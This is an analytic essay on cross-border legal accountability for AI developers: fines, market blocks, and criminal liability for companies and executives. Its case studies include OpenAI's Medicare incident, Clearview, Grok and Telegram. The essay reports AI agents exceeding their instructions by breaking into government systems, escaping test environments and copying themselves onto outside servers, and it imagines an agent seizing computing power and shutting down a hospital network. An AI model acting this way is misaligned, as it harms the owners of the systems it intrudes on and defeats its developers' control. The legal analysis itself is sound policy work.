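Courts have disagreed about whether the effects ground requires intent. In 1945 an American appeals court applied US competition law to a foreign aluminium cartel because its members had meant to affect the American market and had done so. In a 2017 ruling on the chipmaker Intel, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether an immediate and substantial effect in the EU was foreseeable. The European test is better suited to cases where a developer crosses a red line without choosing to. OpenAI could foresee that its agent would visit Australian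 websites, because it had told the agent to research spending on medicines in Victoria, but the company would dispute that it could foresee a break-in.

The United States also has authority over the intrusion because OpenAI is an American company. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Each country where an agent broke into a computer could claim authority on territorial grounds, and no general rule decides which of them should go first.

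### Fines that Clearview AI did not pay

Clearview AI, a New York company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police a tool for searching them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Several EU regulators decided that Clearview was monitoring people without a legal basis, and Britain's regulator reached a similar conclusion under British law.

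| Regulator | Year of fine | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the original order |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The regulators have collected little of this money. Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying that it had no office or customers in the EU, that the GDPR did not apply to it, and that the decision was unenforceable. It was probably wrong about the law, but it had no European bank account to seize and no European sales to stop, so the regulators could do little to make it pay. Clearview did not file an objection to the Dutch fine, and so lost its chance to appeal.

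Clearview appealed its fine in Britain. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023, reasoning that the case fell outside the regulator's authority because the company's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal largely sided with the regulator and sent the case back. The ruling settled much about prescriptive jurisdiction but did not make the fine easier to collect.

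Australia has had the same trouble. In 2021 its privacy regulator ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of Australians' faces and to delete the ones it had. In August 2024 the regulator said it would not pursue the company further, although it had not established that Clearview had complied.

European officials and campaigners then turned their attention to the people who run Clearview. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine in September 2024, it said it would investigate whether it could also fine the company's directors personally. It argued that directors are liable if they know about a violation and have the power to stop it but don't. In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers.

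A Dutch fine on a director who lives in New York is as hard to collect as one on the company. A criminal case could have more effect, because a manager who faces arrest may have to give up trips to Europe. There is no public record of a penalty from either initiative.

American courts had more success with Clearview. In 2022 the company settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses across the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement, which gives people whose faces are in the database a claim to 23% of the company's value.

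Clearview copied the photographs on purpose, so its case is little help in judging a developer whose model did something the developer didn't intend. But a company with no assets in Europe can ignore a fine for negligence as easily as one for a deliberate violation.

### The EU AI Act's fines

The EU has more leverage over companies that want European customers. Its AI Act covers any company, wherever it is based, that puts a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) on the EU market. Foreign developers must first appoint a representative in the EU, unless they release a less powerful model under an open-source licence. Developers of the most capable models must also test and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

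The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities normally impose the fines for prohibited uses, such as social scoring, which can reach 7% or €35 million. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

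The Commission can also demand documents, run its own tests on a model, require safeguards, and restrict or withdraw the model. A developer can be fined just for refusing access or giving misleading information. There is no public record of a fine under these powers, but the powers are only four months old and a contested case could take years.

The Commission can fine a developer that was merely negligent, so the Act can punish crossings that the developer did not choose. But the Act mostly exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If the experimental model in the Medicare case had broken into a French ministry instead, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission might reply that an agent with live internet access was in such conditions, but no court has settled the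 point.

Even the highest fine may be too small to deter. For the hypothetical developer from the section on asset freezes, which has $30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $900 million. With a 50% chance of detection and an 80% chance that the Commission acts, the $200 million precaution would reduce the developer's expected fines by only about $22 million. If taking the precaution counted as proper care and ruled out a fine altogether, the reduction would be $36 million.

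This developer would still pay the fine, because it makes $2 billion a year in profit in the EU. A developer with the same worldwide revenue but 1% of it in the EU would make $100 million a year in profit there. It could face the same $900 million fine, or nine years of that profit, and if it had no assets in the EU it would do better to leave without paying. The value of the EU market therefore limits what the Commission can collect from a foreign company, even if the law allows a larger fine.

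Excluding the larger developer from the market would hurt it more than a fine would. But the exclusion, like an asset freeze, would have to last more than four years for the precaution to be worth its cost.

### The arrest of Pavel Durov

French authorities have put direct pressure on technology executives. Pavel Durov runs Telegram, a messaging app with over a billion users, from Dubai. French police arrested him at Le Bourget airport outside Paris on 24 August 2024 and could hold him for up to 96 hours (Pavesi and Williams, 2024). Judges then put him under formal investigation for allegedly allowing criminal activity on the app and barred him from leaving the country. According to DW, a formal investigation means that the authorities see enough in a case to pursue it, but it does not imply guilt or necessarily lead to a trial.

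The restrictions lasted more than 14 months. Judges relaxed them in the summer of 2025, letting Durov spend up to two weeks at a time in the United Arab Emirates. On 10 November 2025 they lifted the travel ban completely and dropped the requirement to check in with the police, according to Bloomberg's *Telegram CEO's French Travel Ban Fully Lifted By Investigators* (2025).

The investigation continues. In July 2026 investigators questioned Durov in Paris for more than six hours, according to Internetua's *Павла Дурова понад шість годин допитували в Парижі у справі щодо Telegram* (2026). His lawyers say the authorities have still produced no evidence for the accusations.

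The arrest seems to have changed Telegram's behaviour long before any verdict. Durov promised in December 2024 to strengthen moderation. Citizen Digital's *Telegram founder questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app* reports that people working on organised crime cases told the news agency AFP that Telegram had become more cooperative since the arrest. These people have an interest in presenting the arrest as a success, but they also see how Telegram responds to their requests.

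Russia has also tried to put pressure on Durov, Telegram's founder, without having him in custody. Its security service charged him with aiding terrorism in July 2026 and issued an international warrant, according to *Russia charges Telegram founder Durov with aiding terrorism* (Connor, 2026). Soon afterwards, Telegram's X account posted a picture of him making an obscene gesture. He has French, Emirati and Caribbean passports and has not lived in Russia for years.

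A developer that defies a government is not always acting irresponsibly. Durov, for example, left Russia in 2014 after resisting demands for user data. Governments can use the powers that punish a company for neglecting safety to punish it for refusing to help with surveillance.

### The French case against X, Grok and Elon Musk

France's investigation of X, Elon Musk's social media platform, has become a test of how far a state can pursue executives over an AI model's output. Hendrix (2026), in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*, traces the case to two complaints in January 2025 about changes to the platform's algorithm. Prosecutors opened a formal criminal investigation that July, and X refused to give them access to the algorithm and real-time data on users' posts.

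Prosecutors then extended the case to Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI develops and X offers to its users. In November 2025 they began investigating French-language posts in which Grok had questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz, because Holocaust denial is a crime in France. In January 2026 they widened the investigation to include sexualised images of real people, which Grok had been generating in huge numbers at users' request.

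On 3 February French authorities searched X's Paris office and asked Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to attend voluntary interviews on 20 April. X denied wrongdoing, and Musk called the search a "political attack". Neither Musk nor Yaccarino attended the interviews.

France had also asked the United States for help. The Justice Department reportedly refused in a two-page letter, accusing France of trying to regulate an American company's business through prosecution (Uren, 2026, *Musk Snubs French Authorities*). The Paris prosecutor's office said it had no knowledge of such a letter and stressed that the French justice system was independent (CP24, 2026).

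Prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges in May. According to Internazionale's *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), they asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three of Musk's companies under formal investigation. If the suspects ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation. In a book due out in September, Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, still calls for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026), so the judges had probably not taken that step by late August.

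Uren doubts that France would have arrested Musk even if he had come in April. Durov is a French citizen who flew into Paris, whereas Musk is an American with his government's support and no need to visit France. A warrant would still make it riskier for him to travel in the EU, because French judges can ask other member countries to arrest a suspect and send him to France.

The Grok investigation is closer than the Clearview or Telegram cases to a crossing that no one chose, because the model itself wrote the posts and made the pictures. There is no sign that anyone at xAI asked for Holocaust denial. The images are harder for the company to defend, since it chose to offer image editing and kept offering it after the abuse became public. Prosecutors have also suggested a possible financial motive tied to a planned stock market listing (Fortune, 2026). If they could prove one, the case would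 be much more about a deliberate business decision than a failure of control.

### Australia's inquiry and planned regulator

Australia has used milder methods. In late September 2026 a parliamentary inquiry called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, to appear, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Parliament can compel a witness who is in Australia, but not one who is in California. At the hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, spoke for the company. Anthropic's witnesses were Dave Orr, who leads its safeguards work, and Jeffrey Bleich, its international envoy.

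The committee still learned something useful. Kwon agreed that the Medicare break-in might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. Orr said that Anthropic had searched for similar intrusions into Australian government systems and found none. Both companies welcomed a duty to report AI incidents. They had good commercial and political reasons to cooperate with a government that was about to write new rules for them.

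The government announced those rules on 10 November, together with its planned AI safety regulator. Developers will have to build security into every stage of making a model, manage serious risks, let outside experts test their systems and publish their safety plans. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers will also have to tell the government quickly about hacks and other serious incidents. It also reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the review that followed the breach.

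A duty to report has an advantage over a ban on harmful behaviour by AI models, because the regulator only has to prove that the developer knew about an incident and failed to report it in time. It does not have to work out why the model misbehaved. OpenAI's four-week delay in the Medicare case, for example, would clearly have breached a 72-hour deadline. But Kwon's admission suggests that officials may never discover some incidents that a developer does not report.

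As in the Clearview case, it is also unclear what would happen if a foreign company did not pay the regulator's fine. OpenAI wants Australian customers and good relations with the government, so it would probably pay a moderate fine. A developer that offered its models free over the internet and had no Australian office could ignore one. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) describes a "catastrophic mismatch" between those with an interest in governing AI and those with the leverage to do so. In 2026, Australia's interest in governing AI grew much faster than its leverage.

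### Closing the market

When a company will not pay, a state can block its products. One objection is that this punishes users. Italy provided evidence of the effect on users in 2023, when its data-protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. Output in Italy fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block also rose, which may help explain the recovery.

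OpenAI had no office in the EU when Italy blocked ChatGPT, so Italy had little to seize. The company still added age checks, published clearer information about its use of personal data, and gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. Italy then let ChatGPT return. The block inconvenienced users for a month and led to changes that also applied elsewhere in Europe.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this influence the Brussels effect. If a company cannot afford to leave a large market, and making a separate version for it is expensive, the strictest large market's rules can end up applying everywhere. Safety testing should spread this way, because a developer that tests a model properly for Europe does not have to repeat the work for Brazil. Restrictions on particular features spread less easily. In 2024, Meta kept the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2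 models out of the EU and released them elsewhere.

Blocking can also work against a hostile company. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court suspended X after the company closed its local office and refused to name a legal representative. More than 20 million Brazilians lost access. The court had also frozen the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, to cover X's fines. The court let X return after more than five weeks, once it had appointed a representative, blocked the accounts the court had listed, and paid its fines. Critics saw the original orders to block accounts as censorship, and it is questionable whether Starlink should have been held liable for X's fines.

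The evidence from other blocks is weaker. Indonesia and Malaysia had suspended Grok by 11 January 2026, according to Indonesia Tribune's *It's a Scam* (2026). Three days later X announced limits on editing pictures of real people, but regulators and politicians in many countries were also pressing it, so the two suspensions may have made little difference. Investigations later found that the limits did not fully work. Russia began restricting Telegram in August 2025, and its communications regulator said the following February that the company still had not complied.

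Italy and Brazil made demands that the companies could meet within weeks, such as adding an age check or appointing a lawyer. But if a model has broken into computers for reasons its developer does not understand, the developer may be unable to satisfy the regulator even if it wants to return to the market. Blocking the model would then protect local users but do little to improve it.

A block also does not affect models that a developer uses only internally, including the kind that entered the Medicare portal. The threat of losing a large market could still make the company more careful with them, if the regulator can block its public products over failures in internal testing. Users would then lose products that were not involved in the failure. A regulator could limit this harm by barring only new releases.

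## Criminal responsibility of companies, executives and engineers

Fines and market bans penalize a company and often its customers. Prosecution can imprison the people who made the decisions, a penalty that their home state cannot offset with subsidies. But prosecutors must show that somebody committed a crime, and there may have been no crime if nobody chose to cross the red line.

### What the International Criminal Court can try

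The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try four crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, defines them narrowly. A killing is a crime against humanity only if it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that carries out the policy of a state or organisation. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict. An agent that breaks into a statistics website in peacetime and a model that copies itself onto another company's servers both fall far outside these definitions.

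The ICC prosecutor's December 2025 policy on cyber-enabled crimes treats computers as a new means of committing crimes already on the court's list. It leaves ordinary hacking to national courts.

The ICC can normally act only if the crime took place in a member state or the suspect is a citizen of one, and only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to prosecute. The United States and China are not members, but an American executive could still face trial for a crime committed in Australia, which is a member.

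The International Criminal Court (ICC) cannot try companies, because Article 25 of the Rome Statute limits it to "natural persons", meaning human beings. France proposed including companies during the 1998 negotiations, but the delegates could not agree. Other international courts have occasionally convicted companies. In 2016, for example, the Special Tribunal for Lebanon fined a newspaper publisher €6,000 for contempt. An ICC prosecutor who wanted to punish an AI company would have to charge individuals.

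Three articles would then decide whether those individuals were guilty:

- Article 25 lists the ways of taking part in a crime. A person can commit it alone, with others or through someone else, order or encourage it, help "for the purpose of facilitating" it, or contribute to a group's crime.
- Article 28 makes superiors responsible for crimes by subordinates that they failed to prevent or report. A military commander is liable if he should have known about the crimes. A civilian superior, such as a chief executive, must have known or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.
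- Article 30 sets the usual mens rea, which is intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

### Four invented cases

*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) tests these rules on four hypothetical cases. In the simplest, a government's cyber specialist secretly corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals and shelters for military targets. The specialist wants civilians to die, and they do. If the tampering counts as an attack, the specialist has committed a war crime directly, because using the weapon this way is much like pulling a trigger.

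In another case, a general sends an autonomous weapon into a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and it destroys a school. The general did not want this but accepted the risk, which is recklessness. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but Article 30 normally requires more. The general's guilt could therefore depend on which court heard the case.

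Coco also imagines a software engineer at an intelligence agency who programs a social media algorithm to promote posts inciting violence against an ethnic minority, which mobs then attack. The engineer may be guilty of instigation, meaning encouraging others to commit a crime, if the posts influenced the attackers. The engineer need not have known who the attackers would be. Prosecutors could look for evidence in internal messages and design choices.

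In the last case, an intelligence officer oversees a surveillance system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, knowing that it is biased and open to misuse. The government uses it to round people up. Under customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, knowingly assisting a crime may be enough for a conviction. The ICC requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, so it might not convict the officer.

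In each of these cases, a person either committed the final crime or foresaw what the machine would do. Convicting anyone is much harder in what Coco, following other scholars, calls a "hard AI crime", in which the system acts unpredictably and no person's wrongful act explains the result. Helping, encouraging and failing to supervise are criminal only when somebody else commits a crime. A machine cannot have a guilty mind, so if it acted alone, there was no crime to assist. Article 28 has the same gap, because it covers crimes committed by subordinates, and an AI system is a tool.

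### An executive who knew of a general risk

Suppose a developer tests an agent while two countries are at war. An internal report has warned the chief executive of a 5% chance that agents like this one will break into outside systems. Without being told to, the agent searches for computing power and shuts down a hospital network in the war zone, and patients die.

The executive knew that something of the kind might happen, but Article 30 requires awareness that it will happen, which ICC judges have interpreted as virtual certainty. A 5% risk is far below that standard. The prosecutor couldn't rely on Article 28 either, because no human subordinate committed a crime. The executive would almost certainly go free, and probably no prosecutor would bring the case.

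The answer changes if the executive learned that the agent was attacking hospitals and let it continue. Coco argues that a person with a legal duty to stop an AI system can be guilty of deliberately leaving it running. Repeated incidents also matter, because someone who has watched the same agent break out of every previous test can hardly claim they thought another escape was unlikely. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face attack but did not understand them. That looks like negligence at most, which is generally not enough for an international crime.

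Coco suggests that states could lower the threshold to cover people who take too little care in designing or deploying AI. The legal scholar Christine Carpenter goes further and would apply strict liability to AI-enabled attacks that count as "ultrahazardous". Seven-eighths of the ICC's members would have to ratify any change to its general rules on guilt, so neither idea is likely to become part of the Rome Statute soon.

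### Business people who supplied atrocities

Courts have convicted business people of helping to commit atrocities, but only with strong evidence of what they knew. Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg company that supplied Auschwitz and other camps with Zyklon B, a cyanide-based pesticide. In March 1946 a British military court tried him with his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and a technician, Joachim Drosihn. The court's legal adviser said the prosecution had to prove that the men knew the gas was for killing human beings. He added that Drosihn's knowledge would not make him guilty unless he could influence the deliveries. The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death and acquitted Drosihn.

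The directors of IG Farben, a German chemical group, faced a similar charge at Nuremberg. The company owned a large share of Degesch, which controlled sales of Zyklon B, and some of the directors sat on Degesch's supervisory board. In 1948 the American judges accepted that the SS had murdered prisoners with the gas, but acquitted the directors on this charge. The camps also used Zyklon B against lice, so even large deliveries did not prove that the directors knew it was being used to kill people. The judges convicted 13 of the 23 defendants on other grounds, chiefly slave labour and the plunder of factories in occupied countries.

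In 1947, judges sentenced the steel magnate Friedrich Flick to seven years in prison, partly for giving money to the SS. They reasoned that anyone who knowingly funds a criminal organisation is at least an accessory to its crimes, and they did not require him to have known about each murder.

In the 1980s the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's government more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas. Iraq used the gas against Iranians and Kurds. The minimum form of intent in Dutch law is conditional intent, which means knowingly accepting a considerable chance of a result. In 2007 an appeal court found that van Anraat's intent exceeded this minimum, because he was well aware that Iraq would use the gas in the ordinary course of events. It sentenced him to 17 years for complicity in war crimes, which the Supreme Court later cut by six months. The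 appeal court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew Saddam intended to destroy the Kurds.

The van Anraat case would be a serious warning to a developer that kept selling a model to a security service after learning that the service used it to select civilians for killing. It is much less relevant to red-line crossings that nobody chose, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer on its own. In Tesch, Flick and van Anraat, someone other than the defendant meant to commit the crime, and the courts asked whether the defendant knew about that person's plans.

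The Zyklon B case also helps junior engineers, because Drosihn's lack of influence counted in his favour even if he knew how the gas was being used. A researcher who warns managers that a test is dangerous but cannot stop it has a better defence than a manager who ignores the warning.

### Why a break-in can be nobody's crime

Most crossings would go to national courts, if they went to court at all. Australia's basic hacking offence, which carries up to two years in prison, shows why prosecution can be difficult. Prosecutors must prove that a person caused access to restricted data, intended to do so, and knew the access was unauthorised.

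According to Information Age, the Medicare agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to the Medicare portal. A human who did this would find it hard to deny intent. But the agent is not a legal person, and no public evidence suggests that any OpenAI employee knew what the agent was doing.

Even when the company is charged, both American and English law require a human with a guilty mind, as Slabe points out. American law holds a company responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work and for its benefit, while English law holds it responsible for what a senior manager does within their authority.

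Australian law is somewhat more flexible because a corporate culture that tolerates an offence can establish the company's guilty state of mind. An employee, officer or agent (a person who acts for the company, not an AI system) must still carry out the act. Prosecutors might argue that the staff who started the test run caused the access, and that the company was at fault because it had a culture of ignoring escapes. No Australian court is known to have accepted such an argument.

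Avinash Singh, a Sydney criminal lawyer, says no Australian offence currently covers harm by AI "without human intent or negligence" (Taylor, 2026, *Humans or robots?*). The gap is wider for hacking, because a developer that left its test environment open through gross negligence couldn't be convicted of hacking for that alone. Prosecutors would have a stronger basis for charges if an agent killed someone, because manslaughter law in many countries already covers gross negligence.

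### Three repairs

The American law professor Mihailis Diamantis would treat a company's AI much like an employee. If the company controls the system and benefits from what it does, the system's acts would count as the company's own. A court would infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct.

Under this approach, one break-in would prove little about OpenAI's state of mind, but its warnings to more than 100 organisations suggest a pattern. The company could reply that it did not control an agent that exceeded its instructions. Judges would then have to decide whether control means being able to switch a system off or directing what it does.

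Slabe objects that Diamantis's rule applies regardless of the quality of the company's safeguards. The rule therefore gives a developer less reason to take care than a negligence rule would, as strict liability does in Shavell's analysis.

Slabe instead proposes a failure-to-prevent offence, based on a 2023 British law against failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. The company would avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. A court could order a convicted company to withdraw a model or run a supervised compliance programme.

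This puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the records. The proposal also counts internal use as deployment, so it covers experimental models like the one in the Medicare case. But the harm in that case was modest and might have fallen below the threshold. The attack on Hugging Face would be a more promising case for a prosecutor.

British experience suggests that courts could take a long time to settle what counts as reasonable. Britain created the first offence of this kind, failing to prevent bribery, in 2010. Prosecutors have settled most of the large cases without a trial, including one with Rolls-Royce for £497 million in 2017. The first jury to consider whether a company's precautions were adequate convicted Skansen Interiors in 2018. The firm was small, had stopped trading and had no assets, so the judge imposed no penalty. It had reported itself to the authorities, so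 its conviction gives other companies little encouragement to do the same.

Slabe expects few convictions and argues that the aim is to change how the industry behaves. That seems reasonable for developers whose lawyers worry about a trial, but the threat of prosecution does less to deter a foreign company that never intends to appear in court.

American courts can also punish executives for offences they neither took part in nor knew about. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1943 because he had a responsible share in the business that broke the law. In 1975 it also upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors had warned Park about rodents in the company's warehouses, but he left the problem to subordinates he considered dependable,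 and the rodents were still there at the next inspection. An executive in Park's position can escape conviction by showing he was powerless to prevent the violation.

Park is probably the closest precedent for a chief executive who knows that test environments leak and trusts a team to fix the leaks. But Park was fined only $250, and the Supreme Court has mostly reserved this kind of liability for public-welfare laws with modest penalties. Prison is still possible, and in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for Jack and Peter DeCoster, whose company's eggs had made thousands of people ill with salmonella. They had pleaded guilty but argued that the constitution forbade imprisoning them for something they had not known about. Two of the three judges rejected that argument.

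| Repair | What prosecutors must prove | Do precautions matter? | Who faces punishment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat the AI's acts as the company's (Diamantis) | The company controlled and benefited from the AI, and a pattern of harm reveals its state of mind | Not directly | The company |
| Failure-to-prevent offence (Slabe) | The company's AI caused serious harm | Yes, reasonable precautions are a complete defence | The company |
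| Officer liability (*Dotterweich* and *Park*) | The company broke a public-welfare law, and the officer had the authority to prevent it | Only if the officer was powerless to prevent the violation | The executive |

A legislature could combine a failure-to-prevent offence with personal liability for the executive in charge of testing. Slabe worked on a similar approach as a policy adviser in Australia. Workplace manslaughter laws there require negligence and a death, and they expose companies to fines of tens of millions of dollars and their officers to up to 25 years in prison.

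### Australia's plans

PM&C's review of the Medicare incident argues that the market rewards companies for building more capable systems quickly, so regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety, backed by "meaningful consequences for harmful ...". The review also says that advanced AI is likely to keep behaving in ways that even its developers struggle to predict. This makes criminal law awkward to use, because courts are reluctant to blame people for what they could not foresee.

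Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes the review's eighth recommendation, which is that the Attorney-General's Department consider two changes to the criminal law in consultation with the federal police and other agencies. One is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The other is a failure-to-prevent offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent.

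Criminal penalties for breaking safety rules would be more useful for catching failures early, because prosecutors could charge a developer that repeatedly skipped compulsory tests before any harm occurred. The failure-to-prevent offence deals better with a crossing that no specific rule covers. Its wording leaves open whether prosecutors must prove that the company's precautions were inadequate or the company must prove that they were reasonable, as Slabe would require. It also mentions only companies, although Singh expects it to cover individuals too.

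The government accepted the recommendation, which commits it to examining these options but not to enacting them. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". A failure-to-prevent offence would fit that aim, because a company could not use ignorance as an excuse if it should have taken more care.

Experts disagree about how much criminal law would add. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt. Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, thinks civil penalties will be "much more useful", according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. He compares them to workplace safety law, where unreasonable conduct leads to a civil penalty and only reckless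 disregard for safety leads to criminal charges. Michael Duffy of Monash University supports both civil and criminal penalties but warns that proving fault and foreseeability will be hard.

Santow's position works better when a developer crosses a red line without meaning to. Regulators can impose civil penalties on a lower standard of proof, and most testing failures are careless rather than reckless. Walsh is right that a fine can be small next to a developer's revenue, but a government can fix that by raising the maximum fine or excluding the company from the market.

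OpenAI is very unlikely to face charges over the Medicare incident. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that the company will not face criminal penalties, although Information Age reported that several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027, and Australian parliaments rarely make new crimes retrospective. But existing law sets no time limit on prosecuting a person for unauthorised access, so police could in theory reopen the matter if evidence emerged that someone at OpenAI had known about the intrusion while it was happening.

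### Prison as a deterrent

A government can refund a fine, and although it cannot serve an executive's prison term, it can shorten the sentence. In 1948, an American court at Nuremberg sentenced the arms manufacturer Alfried Krupp to 12 years in prison and confiscated his property. In 1951, when the United States was seeking West Germany as an ally, the American high commissioner released him and returned his property.

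How much a threat of prison deters people depends mainly on whether they believe it. The executive in the earlier example owns 0.1% of the developer, so they lose $10 million when outside states impose a $10 billion penalty. With a 0.5 chance of detection and a 0.8 chance that those states act, the precaution saves the executive an expected $240,000.

Suppose the executive would pay $50 million to avoid two years in prison. If prison were as likely as the company's penalty, the precaution would be worth $1.2 million to the executive. But a foreign prosecutor might have only a 5% chance of getting the executive into court and winning a conviction. The precaution would then be worth $75,000 to the executive, and the threat of prison would have less effect than the company's fine.

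Cartel cases provide the best evidence that prison frightens business people. The average American sentence for cartel offences rose from about eight months in the 1990s to about 20 months in the following decade. Justice Department officials say they have uncovered cartels that fixed prices in Europe and Asia but not in the United States, because their members were afraid of going to jail. They also say that companies offer to pay higher fines to keep their executives out of prison, but never offer prison time for executives in exchange for lower fines.

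The officials have an interest in saying so, and nobody can count the cartels that never formed. A more generous leniency programme for companies that confess also began in the same years. The main difficulty for AI is that an executive can be sure of avoiding prison for price-fixing by not fixing prices, whereas an AI executive who takes every precaution may still see a model cross a red line. A reasonable-precautions defence removes much of this difference if executives trust foreign courts to apply it fairly.

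A law that courts seldom use will deter few people. Australia made cartel conduct a crime in 2009, but nobody received a prison term for it until 2022. A court then sentenced four members of a money-transfer cartel and released them all without requiring them to serve any time.

### Getting the defendant to court

Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. In 2008 Britain's highest court refused to extradite Ian Norris, the British former head of the engineering company Morgan Crucible, to the United States for price-fixing, because price-fixing by itself had not been a crime in Britain at the time of the alleged conduct. The United States had also charged him with trying to obstruct its investigation, which was a crime in both countries. Britain extradited him on the obstruction charges in 2010, and an American court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

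A new Australian AI offence would face the same obstacle in California. An American judge could not extradite an OpenAI executive for failing to prevent harm by an AI unless American law punished comparable conduct. American law could change, as several US senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Even if it did, the US secretary of state could refuse to hand the executive over.

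Prosecutors often have to wait for a defendant to travel. German police arrested Romano Pisciotti, an Italian whom the United States accused of rigging the market in marine hoses, when he changed planes in Frankfurt in June 2013. Germany would not have extradited one of its own citizens, but it sent Pisciotti to the United States in 2014, making him the first person extradited there on a cartel charge. He was sentenced to two years in prison.

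Italian police arrested Van Anraat in 1989 at the request of the United States, but a court released him and he fled to Baghdad. He lived there until the American invasion in 2003, then went home to the Netherlands, where police arrested him in 2004. His case shows that a friendly government can help a suspect avoid a warrant for years, but also that a warrant can still matter after 15 years.

### Who ends up in prison

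The people prosecutors can catch may not be those most responsible. After Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, FBI agents arrested Oliver Schmidt, a manager, at Miami airport in January 2017 as he returned from a holiday. He received seven years in prison. James Liang, an engineer living in California, received 40 months. American prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he stayed in Germany.

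AI development makes it even easier to blame the wrong person. Coco describes a "problem of many hands", in which programmers, managers and users all contribute to a system and none of them fully controls the result. In Arizona in 2018, for example, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged Rafaela Vasquez, the employee who was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators had found her inattentive but had also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of its drivers.

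A strong argument for the *Park* approach over a general search for someone to blame is that it directs prosecutors towards people with the authority to prevent the harm. A company could still undermine it by giving an expendable manager the title of head of safety, so the law would have to base liability on the actual power to stop a test rather than on job title.

Criminal liability might also drive away the staff a careful developer needs most. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each for manslaughter, after they played down the danger before a deadly earthquake in L'Aquila. The head of Italy's commission on major risks and several colleagues resigned. An appeal court acquitted the scientists two years later. AI safety researchers facing similar risks could move to other work, or to a developer that no foreign prosecutor can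 reach, though there is no good evidence on how many would.

If an offence depends on knowledge, managers may also prefer not to receive a safety researcher's memo about a dangerous model, because the memo would be evidence that the company knew. A failure-to-prevent offence avoids this problem if courts treat deliberate ignorance as a failure to take precautions.

Fear of prison can also lead people to hide an incident, but concealment is easier to prosecute than accidentally crossing a red line because it is deliberate. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's head of security, hid a large theft of customer data from US regulators in 2016. A jury convicted him of obstruction in 2022, even though other people had committed the theft. He received three years' probation.

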